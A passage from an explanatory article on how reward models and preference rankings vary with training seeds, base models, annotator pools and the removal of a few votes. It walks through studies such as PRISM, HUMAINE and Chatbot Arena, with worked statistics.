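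In one pair, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both replies asked what kind of routine the user wanted. The mean margin was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the order of the training data effectively decided the winner. In another pair, one reply refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other claimed to provide it. The refusal won by a mean margin of 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. That standard deviation is over four times the first pair's, but the mean is about nine standard deviations above zero, so the refusal would almost certainly win again if the training data were reshuffled.

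The mean margin was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the reward models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the annotator's label. One such pair had a mean margin of −5.86 and a standard deviation of only 0.75. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the original annotators' on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest margins.

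Many of the labels with strongly negative margins are therefore probably wrong, but GPT-4 and the reward models could also have a preference in common that the annotators did not share. Training more models on reshuffled data would not show which explanation is right, because all ten models already tend to favor the same responses.

### Retraining only the scoring layer

Banerjee and colleagues varied much less in their experiment, since their ten models shared a frozen base and differed only in the scoring layer. They measured the following variances on the four parts of RewardBench.

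| Part of RewardBench | Score of the better answer, median variance | Margin, median variance | Margin, mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The scores varied by similar amounts on all four parts, but the margins varied far more on chat than on reasoning. The mean variances of the margins are well above the medians, so a minority of pairs accounted for much of the disagreement. On chat, the mean variance of 2.37 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5. Variation of that size would reverse many verdicts on pairs with small margins but few on pairs with an average margin of 3 or more.

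These variances are a poor guide to how uncertain the preferences themselves are. Banerjee and colleagues first trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with a single scoring layer on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the base, added nine new scoring layers, and trained all ten for half a pass through the data, so the original layer had more training than the other nine.

Fitting a scoring layer on a frozen base is ordinary logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution. Training to convergence would give all ten layers almost the same margins, so much of the remaining spread probably comes from stopping early. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the 2,060 training steps could move each weight by only about 0.01 or 0.02, roughly the size of a typical random starting weight.

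### New comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested how much a policy's apparent progress depended on the particular comparisons used to train its reward model. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimized a policy against one, and scored it with both. Both scores improved, but the two diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

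The gap measures how much the policy gained from quirks of one reward model that the other lacked. It doesn't show how much of that gain came from the comparisons and how much from other randomness in the two runs. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the gap may also understate the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so they probably shared errors.

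Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and redrew the pairs of responses. For each prompt, an algorithm selected two responses from a pool generated by 30 language models and scored for quality by an LLM judge. They repeated the selection with five seeds and trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset. The standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 1.1 points with a selection rule that always picks the same pair from the same estimates, and 2.5 points with a rule that picks partly at random. Changing only the training seed had also produced a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the first rule added no visible variation. The larger figure for the second rule could be due to chance, because there were only five runs per rule.

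Changing the selection rule had a much larger effect. For the same prompts, the improvement on RewardBench 2 ranged from 10.0 to 33.9 points. The worst rule always paired a response from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. The best rule picked pairs that could plausibly differ greatly in quality. Picking pairs at random gave an improvement of 27.8 points. A developer who rebuilds a dataset by a different method should therefore expect larger changes than one who repeats the same method.

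In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed only the strength of the preference labels, keeping the pairs and preferred responses the same. Each pair had a soft label between 0.5 (a tie) and 1 (a certain preference), set with help from a predictive model. They shuffled these values among pairs in the same group and retrained with the same three seeds, using about 100,000 comparisons and a small base model, DeBERTa.

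Accuracy stayed within one point of a reward model trained on ordinary all-or-nothing labels. The average margin size changed more, falling to 90% of the ordinary model's with the original soft labels and 82% with the shuffled ones. The original labels also gave larger margins than the shuffled ones with four other training losses, by 6 to 9 percentage points. If all margins shrink by the same factor, no verdict changes, but a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty will move less far because the penalty is larger relative to the rewards.

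Researchers can also replace the whole dataset, but this changes what the reward model is supposed to learn. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained the same base model, Pythia-1.4B, separately on five sets of human preferences, covering summaries, answers based on web searches, helpful replies, harmless replies and general conversation. Training on harmlessness data shifted the margins on harmlessness comparisons in one direction, while training on any of the other four datasets shifted them in the opposite direction. Annotators who look for helpfulness reward different things from annotators who look for harmlessness, so this result isn't evidence of how much a reward model changes when its data is redrawn from the same source.

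None of these experiments keeps the seed and base model fixed while drawing a fresh random sample of comparisons from the same source. A bootstrap would approximate this. The developer would draw prompts at random from the existing dataset, allowing repeats, until the new dataset had as many prompts as the old one. All comparisons for a prompt would stay together, since they aren't independent. The developer would then retrain the model and repeat the process many times. Influence functions take less compute because they use gradients to estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if a particular comparison were removed from its data.

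For a scoring layer trained to completion on a frozen base, classical statistics gives a rough answer. If the layer has k weights and the developer redraws M independent comparisons, the variance of a typical pair's margin is about

k / (M · p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that an annotator picks the more popular response. Take a layer with 2,048 weights, as in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, 50,000 comparisons, and p = 75%. The variance is then 0.22, a standard deviation of 0.47. The true margin at p = 75% is 1.1, so two layers trained on separate samples would disagree about such a pair only 2% of the time.

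With 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation rises to about 1.05 and the two layers would disagree 25% of the time. The formula underestimates the variation when there are only five comparisons per weight, so the actual disagreement rate would probably be higher. The formula also applies only to pairs like those in the training data. Margins can vary more for unfamiliar text, or when the reward model's base is also retrained.

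### A new base model

Changing the pretraining seed produces a new base model from the same recipe. Developers more often choose between base models from different companies, which also differ in architecture, pretraining data and later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a base model's value biases carry over to the reward model trained from it.

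The researchers started with ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then classified the words using a dictionary from psychology, in which "agency" words such as "success" and "freedom" concern individual goals, and "communion" words such as "love" and "family" concern relationships.

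Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In earlier work, some of the same researchers tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest.

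Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters and Gemma 2 with two billion, and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

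On the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed until about step 4,000 and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The choice of dataset made little difference to the gap, but the gap narrowed as the number of comparisons grew. Overcoming most of it took about 100,000 comparisons.

That number doesn't apply to other base models. When Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the reward models favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. Qwen2.5's difference from Llama and Gemma persisted with 106,000 comparisons, and on the Skywork data it seemed to widen during training. The gap between Llama and Gemma also remained large in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the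 base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

Christian and colleagues traced the gap back to the base models by treating the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from π₀ has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x).

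For any two language models, we can therefore calculate a reward that would turn one into the other. If Llama is four times as likely as Gemma to answer "Freedom" and half as likely to answer "Love", the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is λ · log 8 higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

The raw ratio can be enormous for words that neither model would ever use, so Christian and colleagues multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. By this measure, the reward that turns the smallest Gemma 2 model into the three-billion-parameter Llama gives its highest score to "Freedom" and its second-lowest to "Love", above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The preferences also differed between versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been pretrained, so later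 instruction training can't be the sole cause.

The evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models is strong, but it is a limited measure of how much a developer's results would change. The tests used one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world, which are far from ordinary chatbot use. Christian and colleagues also fixed the seeds in their own runs, so the gap between Llama and Gemma can't be compared directly with the gap between two seeds, although the ten public models show the same pattern. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights instead of adjusting the whole network and may leave more of the base model's preferences in place than full training would.

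The experiments use different measures, so their results don't fall on a single scale.

| What changed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer only | Banerjee and colleagues | Median margin variance between 0.01 and 1.38 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Eisenstein and colleagues, largest models | Different best-of-16 winner for 43% to 45% of prompts |
| Fine-tuning seed | Melikidze and colleagues | Standard deviation of 1.1 points overall and up to 7.2 on one part of the benchmark |
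| Selected response pairs | Melikidze and colleagues | Standard deviation of 1.1 or 2.5 points, depending on the selection rule |
| Strength of the labels | Lin and colleagues | Accuracy within one point, average margin down from 90% to 82% of the ordinary model's |
| Separate sets of comparisons | Bai and colleagues | A gap between two reward models that opened as the policy moved |
| Pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed | Eisenstein and colleagues, largest models | Different best-of-16 winner for 56% to 60% of prompts |
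| Family of base model | Christian and colleagues | Different value rankings, which converged near 100,000 comparisons for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen |

In Eisenstein and colleagues' largest models, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced 64% to 82% as much disagreement as changing both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. A developer who can't afford to repeat pretraining can therefore learn a good deal about how much its reward model varies by retraining it from the same base.

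### Underspecification

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their reward models to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently from one another on other data. Many possible reward models fit the comparisons about equally well, and chance and the base model determine which of these the developer gets.

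A reward model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it gives weight a to correctness and weight b to length, so that its margin is

a · (difference in correctness) + b · (difference in length).

Suppose also that in every training comparison, the preferred answer is more correct and longer by equal amounts. The margin is then (a + b) times that amount, so training can determine the sum a + b but not the individual weights.

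Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the two differences are always equal, so the gap between a and b never changes. If training brings their sum to 1, a model whose a started 0.8 above b ends with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, while a model whose a started 0.2 below b ends with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. The two models give identical margins on every comparison of the familiar kind, including held-out ones.

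Suppose a policy writes an answer that is two units longer than another but one unit less correct. The first model gives the longer answer a margin of −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, which is a 33% chance of being preferred. The second gives it −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, a 69% chance. Reinforcement learning with the second model would push the policy towards longer, less correct answers, and this problem would not have shown up in the training loss or the held-out accuracy.

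A real reward model has billions of weights and learns its own features, but the example explains much of what these experiments found. During training, a policy produces combinations of features that were rare in the comparisons, so disagreement between reward models grows. Most of a reward model's starting point comes from the base model, so a new pretraining seed adds to the disagreement. The free constant C(x) is an extreme case because no preference comparison can determine it.

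Underspecification also helps explain why more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. In the two-weight example, a million more comparisons of the same kind would change nothing, but a few in which the shorter answer was more correct would start to move both models towards the same weights. Large preference datasets contain some comparisons that separate features like this, but they may be rare for a given pair of values. A base model that starts further away may also need more of them. This could be why 106,000 comparisons were not enough for Qwen, though Christian and colleagues did not test that explanation.

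Sampling error shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons of the same kind, but underspecification shrinks only if the new comparisons separate features that occurred together in the earlier data. To reduce disagreement between retrained models, a developer should therefore ask people to judge pairs on which those models disagree.

This remedy can't find errors that all the retrained models share. If every base model in the two-weight example had started with b larger than a, every retrained model would have favoured the longer, less correct answer, so the developer would have had no reason to ask people about that pair.

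## What changes when different people supply the preferences?

A developer that replaces its annotators can draw new people from the same population, for example by recruiting another 100 adults through the same website with the same screening test. This causes random differences, which shrink as the pool grows. The developer can also change the population, for example by recruiting in India instead of the United States. The new population may have a different average preference, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

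Any comparison between two pools mixes real differences between the populations with chance differences in who was sampled. Suppose 58 of 100 Americans and 50 of 100 Indians prefer response A. More than a quarter of the time, two pools of 100 drawn from a single, evenly divided population would differ by at least eight points, so the gap is weak evidence that the countries differ.

### Redrawing the people in PRISM

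In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to build PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent repeat scores. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them then talked with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening messages, saw replies from up to four randomly chosen models, and rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so which of them won no longer matters, but how much the ranking depended on who took part still does.

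Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by treating two replies to the same message as a match, with a tie if the scores were within five points. They then used a random walk from model to model. Each step picks a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

Repeating the ranking on 1,000 random draws of participants at each of several sample sizes showed that the number of matches falls quickly as the sample gets smaller.

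| People drawn | Matches | Matches per pair of models | People who rated each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 35,320 | 168 | 791 |
| 500 | 14,167 | 67 | 317 |
| 100 | 2,835 | 14 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,417 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 283 | 1 | 6 |

With 100 people, the scores of the top ten models were hard to tell apart, even though the ranking combines each model's results against 20 opponents. Fourteen matches leave a standard error of about 13 percentage points on a win rate near 50%. With the smallest samples, almost any model could come out near the top.

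The ranking of models also changed with the population. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts probably overstate the regional differences, because Kirk and colleagues highlight the largest rise and fall for each model, and each region has far fewer participants than the whole sample. A fairer test would compare each shift with the shifts in random groups of the same size.

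Different people also write different prompts. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. A group that asks about politics more often could therefore produce a different ranking even if its members judged every reply the same way everyone else does.

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different people rated the same reply to the same message. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. For example, eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, one person rated identical replies, usually because two related models gave the same answer, and those scores differed by only 6 points on average. This contrast exaggerates how consistent individuals are, because most of them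 saw the identical replies together and could match the scores. Some of the 35-point gap may also come from some people using the slider more generously than others, but this had little effect on the ranking, which stayed the same when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for each person's typical scores.

Preferences between newer models also vary by group. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' backgrounds. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, the same age groups ranked it second and tenth.

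Small groups again make such shifts look larger. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, and the four ethnic groups it lists each supplied between 1,392 and 14,266 votes. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group averages about 13 votes per pair, roughly as many as PRISM has with 100 people.

### Choosing a model for everyone else

Kirk and colleagues also tested how satisfied a population would be with a model that a small panel had picked for it. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM's representative US sample, and panels of 100 that included only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then looked up that model's ratings from the whole US sample and from three groups within it: women and non-binary people, non-white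 people, and people under 45.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. To see why, suppose people rate one model 5 points higher than another on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 35 points across people. If every panel member rates both models, a panel of 10 picks the less-liked model about 33% of the time, a panel of 20 about 26%, a panel of 50 about 16%, and a panel of 100 about 8%. Real PRISM panels had a harder task because they chose among 21 models, and a typical participant had rated only 14.

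Panels of 100 men did worse for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better for the whole sample but worse for non-white people. This may be because most people in the United States are white, so an all-white panel measures the majority's taste with less noise. It could also be chance, since Kirk and colleagues caution that their samples are too small to represent the population in ways they didn't measure. The UK sample gave similar results.

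The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the times it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. A larger panel could not have found one that suited everyone.

The panels chose among existing models, and no new model was trained on their ratings. Kirk and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train models on different groups' feedback, but that this was beyond the scope of their paper.

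### Training on a representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained language models on the preferences of different groups of PRISM participants. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery subject to quotas. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within 10% of each target share. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

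Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. The lottery assigns each of these panels a probability so that the participant least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then the second least likely, and so on. People who are identical on all seven characteristics have the same chance. Panel members didn't have to live in the United States, and only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's US study.

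They compared four ways of using the data.

| Training set | Comparisons | People | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 57,750 | 1,394 | Every comparison counts equally |
| Reweighted pool | 57,750 | 1,394 | Each person counts in proportion to their chance of selection |
| Drawn panel | 5,737 | 145 | Each panel member counts equally |
| PRISM's own US sample | 9,541 | 230 | Every comparison counts equally |

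Sana and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each set using direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They tested the resulting models against 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in earlier work. They generated 40 questions for each principle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

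The model trained on the drawn panel beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The reweighted model beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%).

The large gap between the panel and the reweighted pool is surprising, because on average they have the same training objective. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on person i's comparisons, πᵢ that person's chance of selection, and k = 145 the panel size. A panel's loss is the sum of its members' Lᵢ divided by k, and averaging over the lottery gives

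average panel loss = (1/k) · Σ πᵢ Lᵢ,

where the sum runs over all 1,394 people. This is exactly the loss for the reweighted pool. Better representation therefore can't by itself explain why one panel did so much better than reweighting.

The size of the training sets could explain it. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which is two passes through the full pool but about 12 through the US sample and 20 through the panel's data. The ranking, with the panel first and the US sample second, follows the number of passes. Sana and colleagues partly tested this by shortening training on the two small sets so that the weights moved about as far as in the other models. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, but the panel's model still made about 12 passes through its data. Training on data from 145 people chosen at random, without quotas, would show how much the quotas contributed.

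The experiment also can't show how much the result depends on which panel the lottery produced, because Sana and colleagues trained on only one. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the questions and the judge's rankings, with the panel fixed. A model trained on a second panel from the same lottery might have won 55% of the time or 68%. A developer could measure this variation by drawing perhaps ten panels, training a model on each and comparing the models. Such experiments are hard to find, and expensive because every panel needs its own training run.

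### Redrawing whole people

A developer who can't recruit new annotators can estimate the effect of changing them with a bootstrap, but only if it redraws people, each with all of their comparisons, instead of single comparisons. Someone who likes long answers will probably show that taste in many of their choices. The 1,394 people in PRISM supplied an average of 41 comparisons each, so redrawing comparisons at random would keep nearly everyone in every new dataset with about the same influence as before, and the mix of tastes would hardly change. Redrawing people leaves out about 37% of them each time and counts some of the others more than once. A bootstrap over prompts also hardly changes the mix of tastes when each annotator judged many prompts.

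The choice of what to redraw can change a study's conclusions. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators compare stories by reasoning models with stories by other models, and tested 18 combinations of models and story qualities. When the researchers redrew pairs of stories, 10 of the 18 results had a 95% interval that excluded an even split. Redrawing annotators was a stricter test, and its results agreed with those of a statistical model that allowed for differences among pairs and among annotators.

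Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of comparisons per person and ρ is the correlation between two comparisons by the same person. It is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average. If ρ is 0, every comparison counts in full. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m, and a person's 41 comparisons carry no more information than one.

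With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the full PRISM pool has a design effect of about 5, so its 57,750 comparisons carry about as much information as 11,500 independent ones. The drawn panel's 5,737 comparisons carry about as much as 1,200. A share near 50% would then vary between random panels with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if all comparisons were independent. Quotas would reduce this variation somewhat if age, religion and the other characteristics predict people's preferences.

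The value of ρ depends on what the developer is measuring. For the share of choices that go to the longer answer, ρ is about 0.1 if half the annotators choose the longer answer 66% of the time and the other half 34%. For the share that go to the answer on the left, ρ might be close to zero. Even if 0.1 is right, the figure of 11,500 is probably too high, because PRISM turns ratings of four replies to one message into up to six comparisons.

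The design effect treats different people as independent, but they may not be. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have not yet measured such a shift. If it exists, redrawing people from the same workforce wouldn't reveal this shared error.

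### More items or more raters?

The design effect gives a simple rule for dividing a budget. With ρ = 0.1, how much information 50,000 comparisons provide depends heavily on how many people supply them.

| People | Comparisons each | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50.9 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.9 | 8,500 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 26,300 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |

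However many comparisons each person makes, the full set can never be as informative as more independent comparisons than the number of people divided by ρ. For the 40 or so contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT, that limit would be 400. Comparisons beyond the limit still help a reward model learn about many kinds of prompt, but 40 people give only a rough estimate of how a wider population feels about something like length. Recruiting and training each person costs money, so a developer would rarely choose the last row.

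A developer must also decide how many people should judge the same item. If K people all judge the same N items, the variance of the average judgment is

a/K + b/N + c/(NK),

where a is the variance between people, b the variance between items, and c the variance left over. A fixed budget fixes NK, so only the first two terms depend on how the developer divides it. With a = 1, b = 4 and 1,000 judgments, those terms add up to 0.13 for 20 people and 50 items. They add up to 0.22 for either 5 people and 200 items or 50 people and 20 items.

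Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this trade-off on ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. They used three resampling procedures:

- When everyone has rated every item, draw items at random with replacement, then draw people once and use their ratings on all the drawn items.
- When people have rated different items, draw items, then draw people separately for each item from those who rated it. This ignores any connection between one person's ratings of different items.
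- When fixed groups of people have rated batches of items, draw batches, then items within each batch, then people from the batch's group.

For each procedure, they simulated two AI models. The first gave ratings resampled from people, and the second gave similar ratings with up to 40% changed at random. They then asked how many human ratings a significance test would need to detect that the second model was worse.

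Ignoring who gave each rating made the test look too powerful. In the DICES dataset, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of the second model's ratings changed, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the researchers drew people once for all items, but 0.019 when they drew people separately for each item. With 20% changed, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough when they drew people separately, but even 50,000 were too few when they drew people once. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

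The best number of people per item depended on the measure. In the toxicity data with batches, one rating per comment was best for accuracy, which uses only the most common label, while twenty were best for a measure that compares the full spread of opinions. In DICES, 1,000 ratings were enough for that measure, with 100 on each of ten conversations.

Ten conversations would be far too few to train a reward model, which must handle prompts on every subject. The simulation also differs from preference training because it tests whether researchers can tell two models apart. A reasonable plan for a reward model would collect one judgment on each of most comparisons, from as many people as the developer can afford, and have many people judge a smaller set to measure how much they disagree.

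### Weighting annotators by reliability

Developers can also try to get more stable results from their existing annotators. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. The method assumes that every response has a hidden quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and that each annotator has a fixed probability of reporting each level when another is true. An algorithm first estimates the quality levels by majority vote. It then alternates between estimating the annotators' error rates from the levels and updating the levels from the error rates, until neither changes much.

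Suppose half of all responses are good, and two annotators disagree about one of them. The annotator who calls it good is right 90% of the time, and the one who calls it bad is right 60% of the time. The odds that the response is good are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) = 6,

which is a probability of 86%. A majority vote would be tied. STABLEVAL gives the response 0.86 of the credit for a good one, while the older Dawid–Skene method uses the same kind of annotator model but rounds the result to a firm label.

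Bonagiri and colleagues define a ranking as stable if it stays similar when they recompute it from a random subset of the annotators. On MT-Bench, 65 annotators judged six language models, and pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time. A model's rank there had an average standard deviation of 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid–Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. The improvement is small, and all three methods had put the models in nearly the same order to begin with. On two datasets with more agreement, every method was perfectly stable, but each of those datasets compared only two systems. On a medical dataset with only two annotators, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than majority voting, at 0.59 places against 0.50. A subset of the original annotators shares their biases, so this test is only weak evidence of how stable the rankings would be with annotators from a new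 population.

A model that assumes one true quality level can treat annotators with different tastes as unreliable. If 30% of annotators prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, the model can give the 30% less weight. The ranking then becomes more stable partly because a minority has lost influence. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, rates a large majority as reliable, and gives less weight to the labels of a smaller group. Language models trained this way scored better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, but those scores don't show whether the smaller group was careless or had different tastes.

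### Whose opinions reward models reflect

The effects of an annotator pool may also be visible in a finished reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave survey questions to seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, and had them score every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with how different groups of people had answered, using a similarity measure where 1 is an exact match.

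The models differed greatly in how closely they matched people overall, with similarity to all participants ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM questions. They were more alike in which groups they matched best. On questions from US opinion surveys, the rank correlation between models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

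This could mean that reward models from different developers are biased towards the same groups. However, three of the seven models came from one developer, OpenAssistant, and the method may produce some of the agreement. It converts scores to probabilities, so the result depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model whose scores differ only slightly will give every answer a similar probability, and so will resemble any group whose members are evenly divided. Even if the models had no political leaning, this would fit Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

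Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed the results, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. So a developer who wants a reward model to reflect a different population will probably need comparisons from that population.

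## Can a few votes change a preference ranking?

Very few votes can decide which language model comes first on a leaderboard if the leading models are almost tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied 57,477 human votes from an early Chatbot Arena dataset and found that removing two of them put a different model in first place.

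The researchers picked those two votes for their effect on the ranking. In a redraw such as PRISM's random panels, the people whose judgments count are chosen at random, so the two-vote result is a worst case and weak evidence about the effect of a typical redraw.

### Finding the votes that matter

Nobody can test every possible removal. MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, notes that there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut with four steps:

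1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and fit the Bradley–Terry scores. Setting a vote's weight to 0 removes it.
2. For two models with neighbouring ranks, estimate how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote lost its weight.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has really changed.

The second step uses a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of each vote as a straight line. Removing vote n changes the gap between models i and j by about

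−(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ).

Here yₙ is 1 if the first model in comparison n won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the probability of a win under the fitted scores. The vector xₙ has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of eᵢ − eⱼ with the scores is the gap between models i and j. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how tightly all the votes constrain the scores.

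The last factor, yₙ − pₙ, is the surprise. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, the surprise is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss, so the loss has 19 times as much influence.

The approximation is easy to check with only two models, A and B. Suppose A wins 5,050 of 10,000 votes. The gap is log(5,050/4,950), or about 0.02, and H is about 2,500. Removing one of A's wins shrinks the gap by 0.495/2,500, or about 0.0002, so the approximation predicts that about 101 removals will close it. Removing 101 does put A behind, with 4,949 wins to B's 4,950.

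The final refit confirms every reversal that Huang and colleagues report. A failed search is weaker evidence that no reversal is possible, because the approximation adds up the effects of single votes and can miss groups that matter only together. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search on several of the same datasets in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They needed to remove five votes from the Chatbot Arena data, where Huang and colleagues needed to remove two, and 179 from a web development leaderboard, where Huang and colleagues needed to remove 18.

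Both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, one of two preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top of the ranking. One visitor asked how to make Python classes that people can install, and preferred the answer from a small open model, Vicuna-13B. Another asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Without these losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper contradicts itself about which version led originally, but deleting a model's losses can only help it.)

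Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly more useful each time. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. Deleting the two votes still wouldn't make the ranking more accurate, because GPT-4-1106-preview probably had some odd losses too, and the search removes only those that hurt its rival.

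### People, LLM judges and basketball

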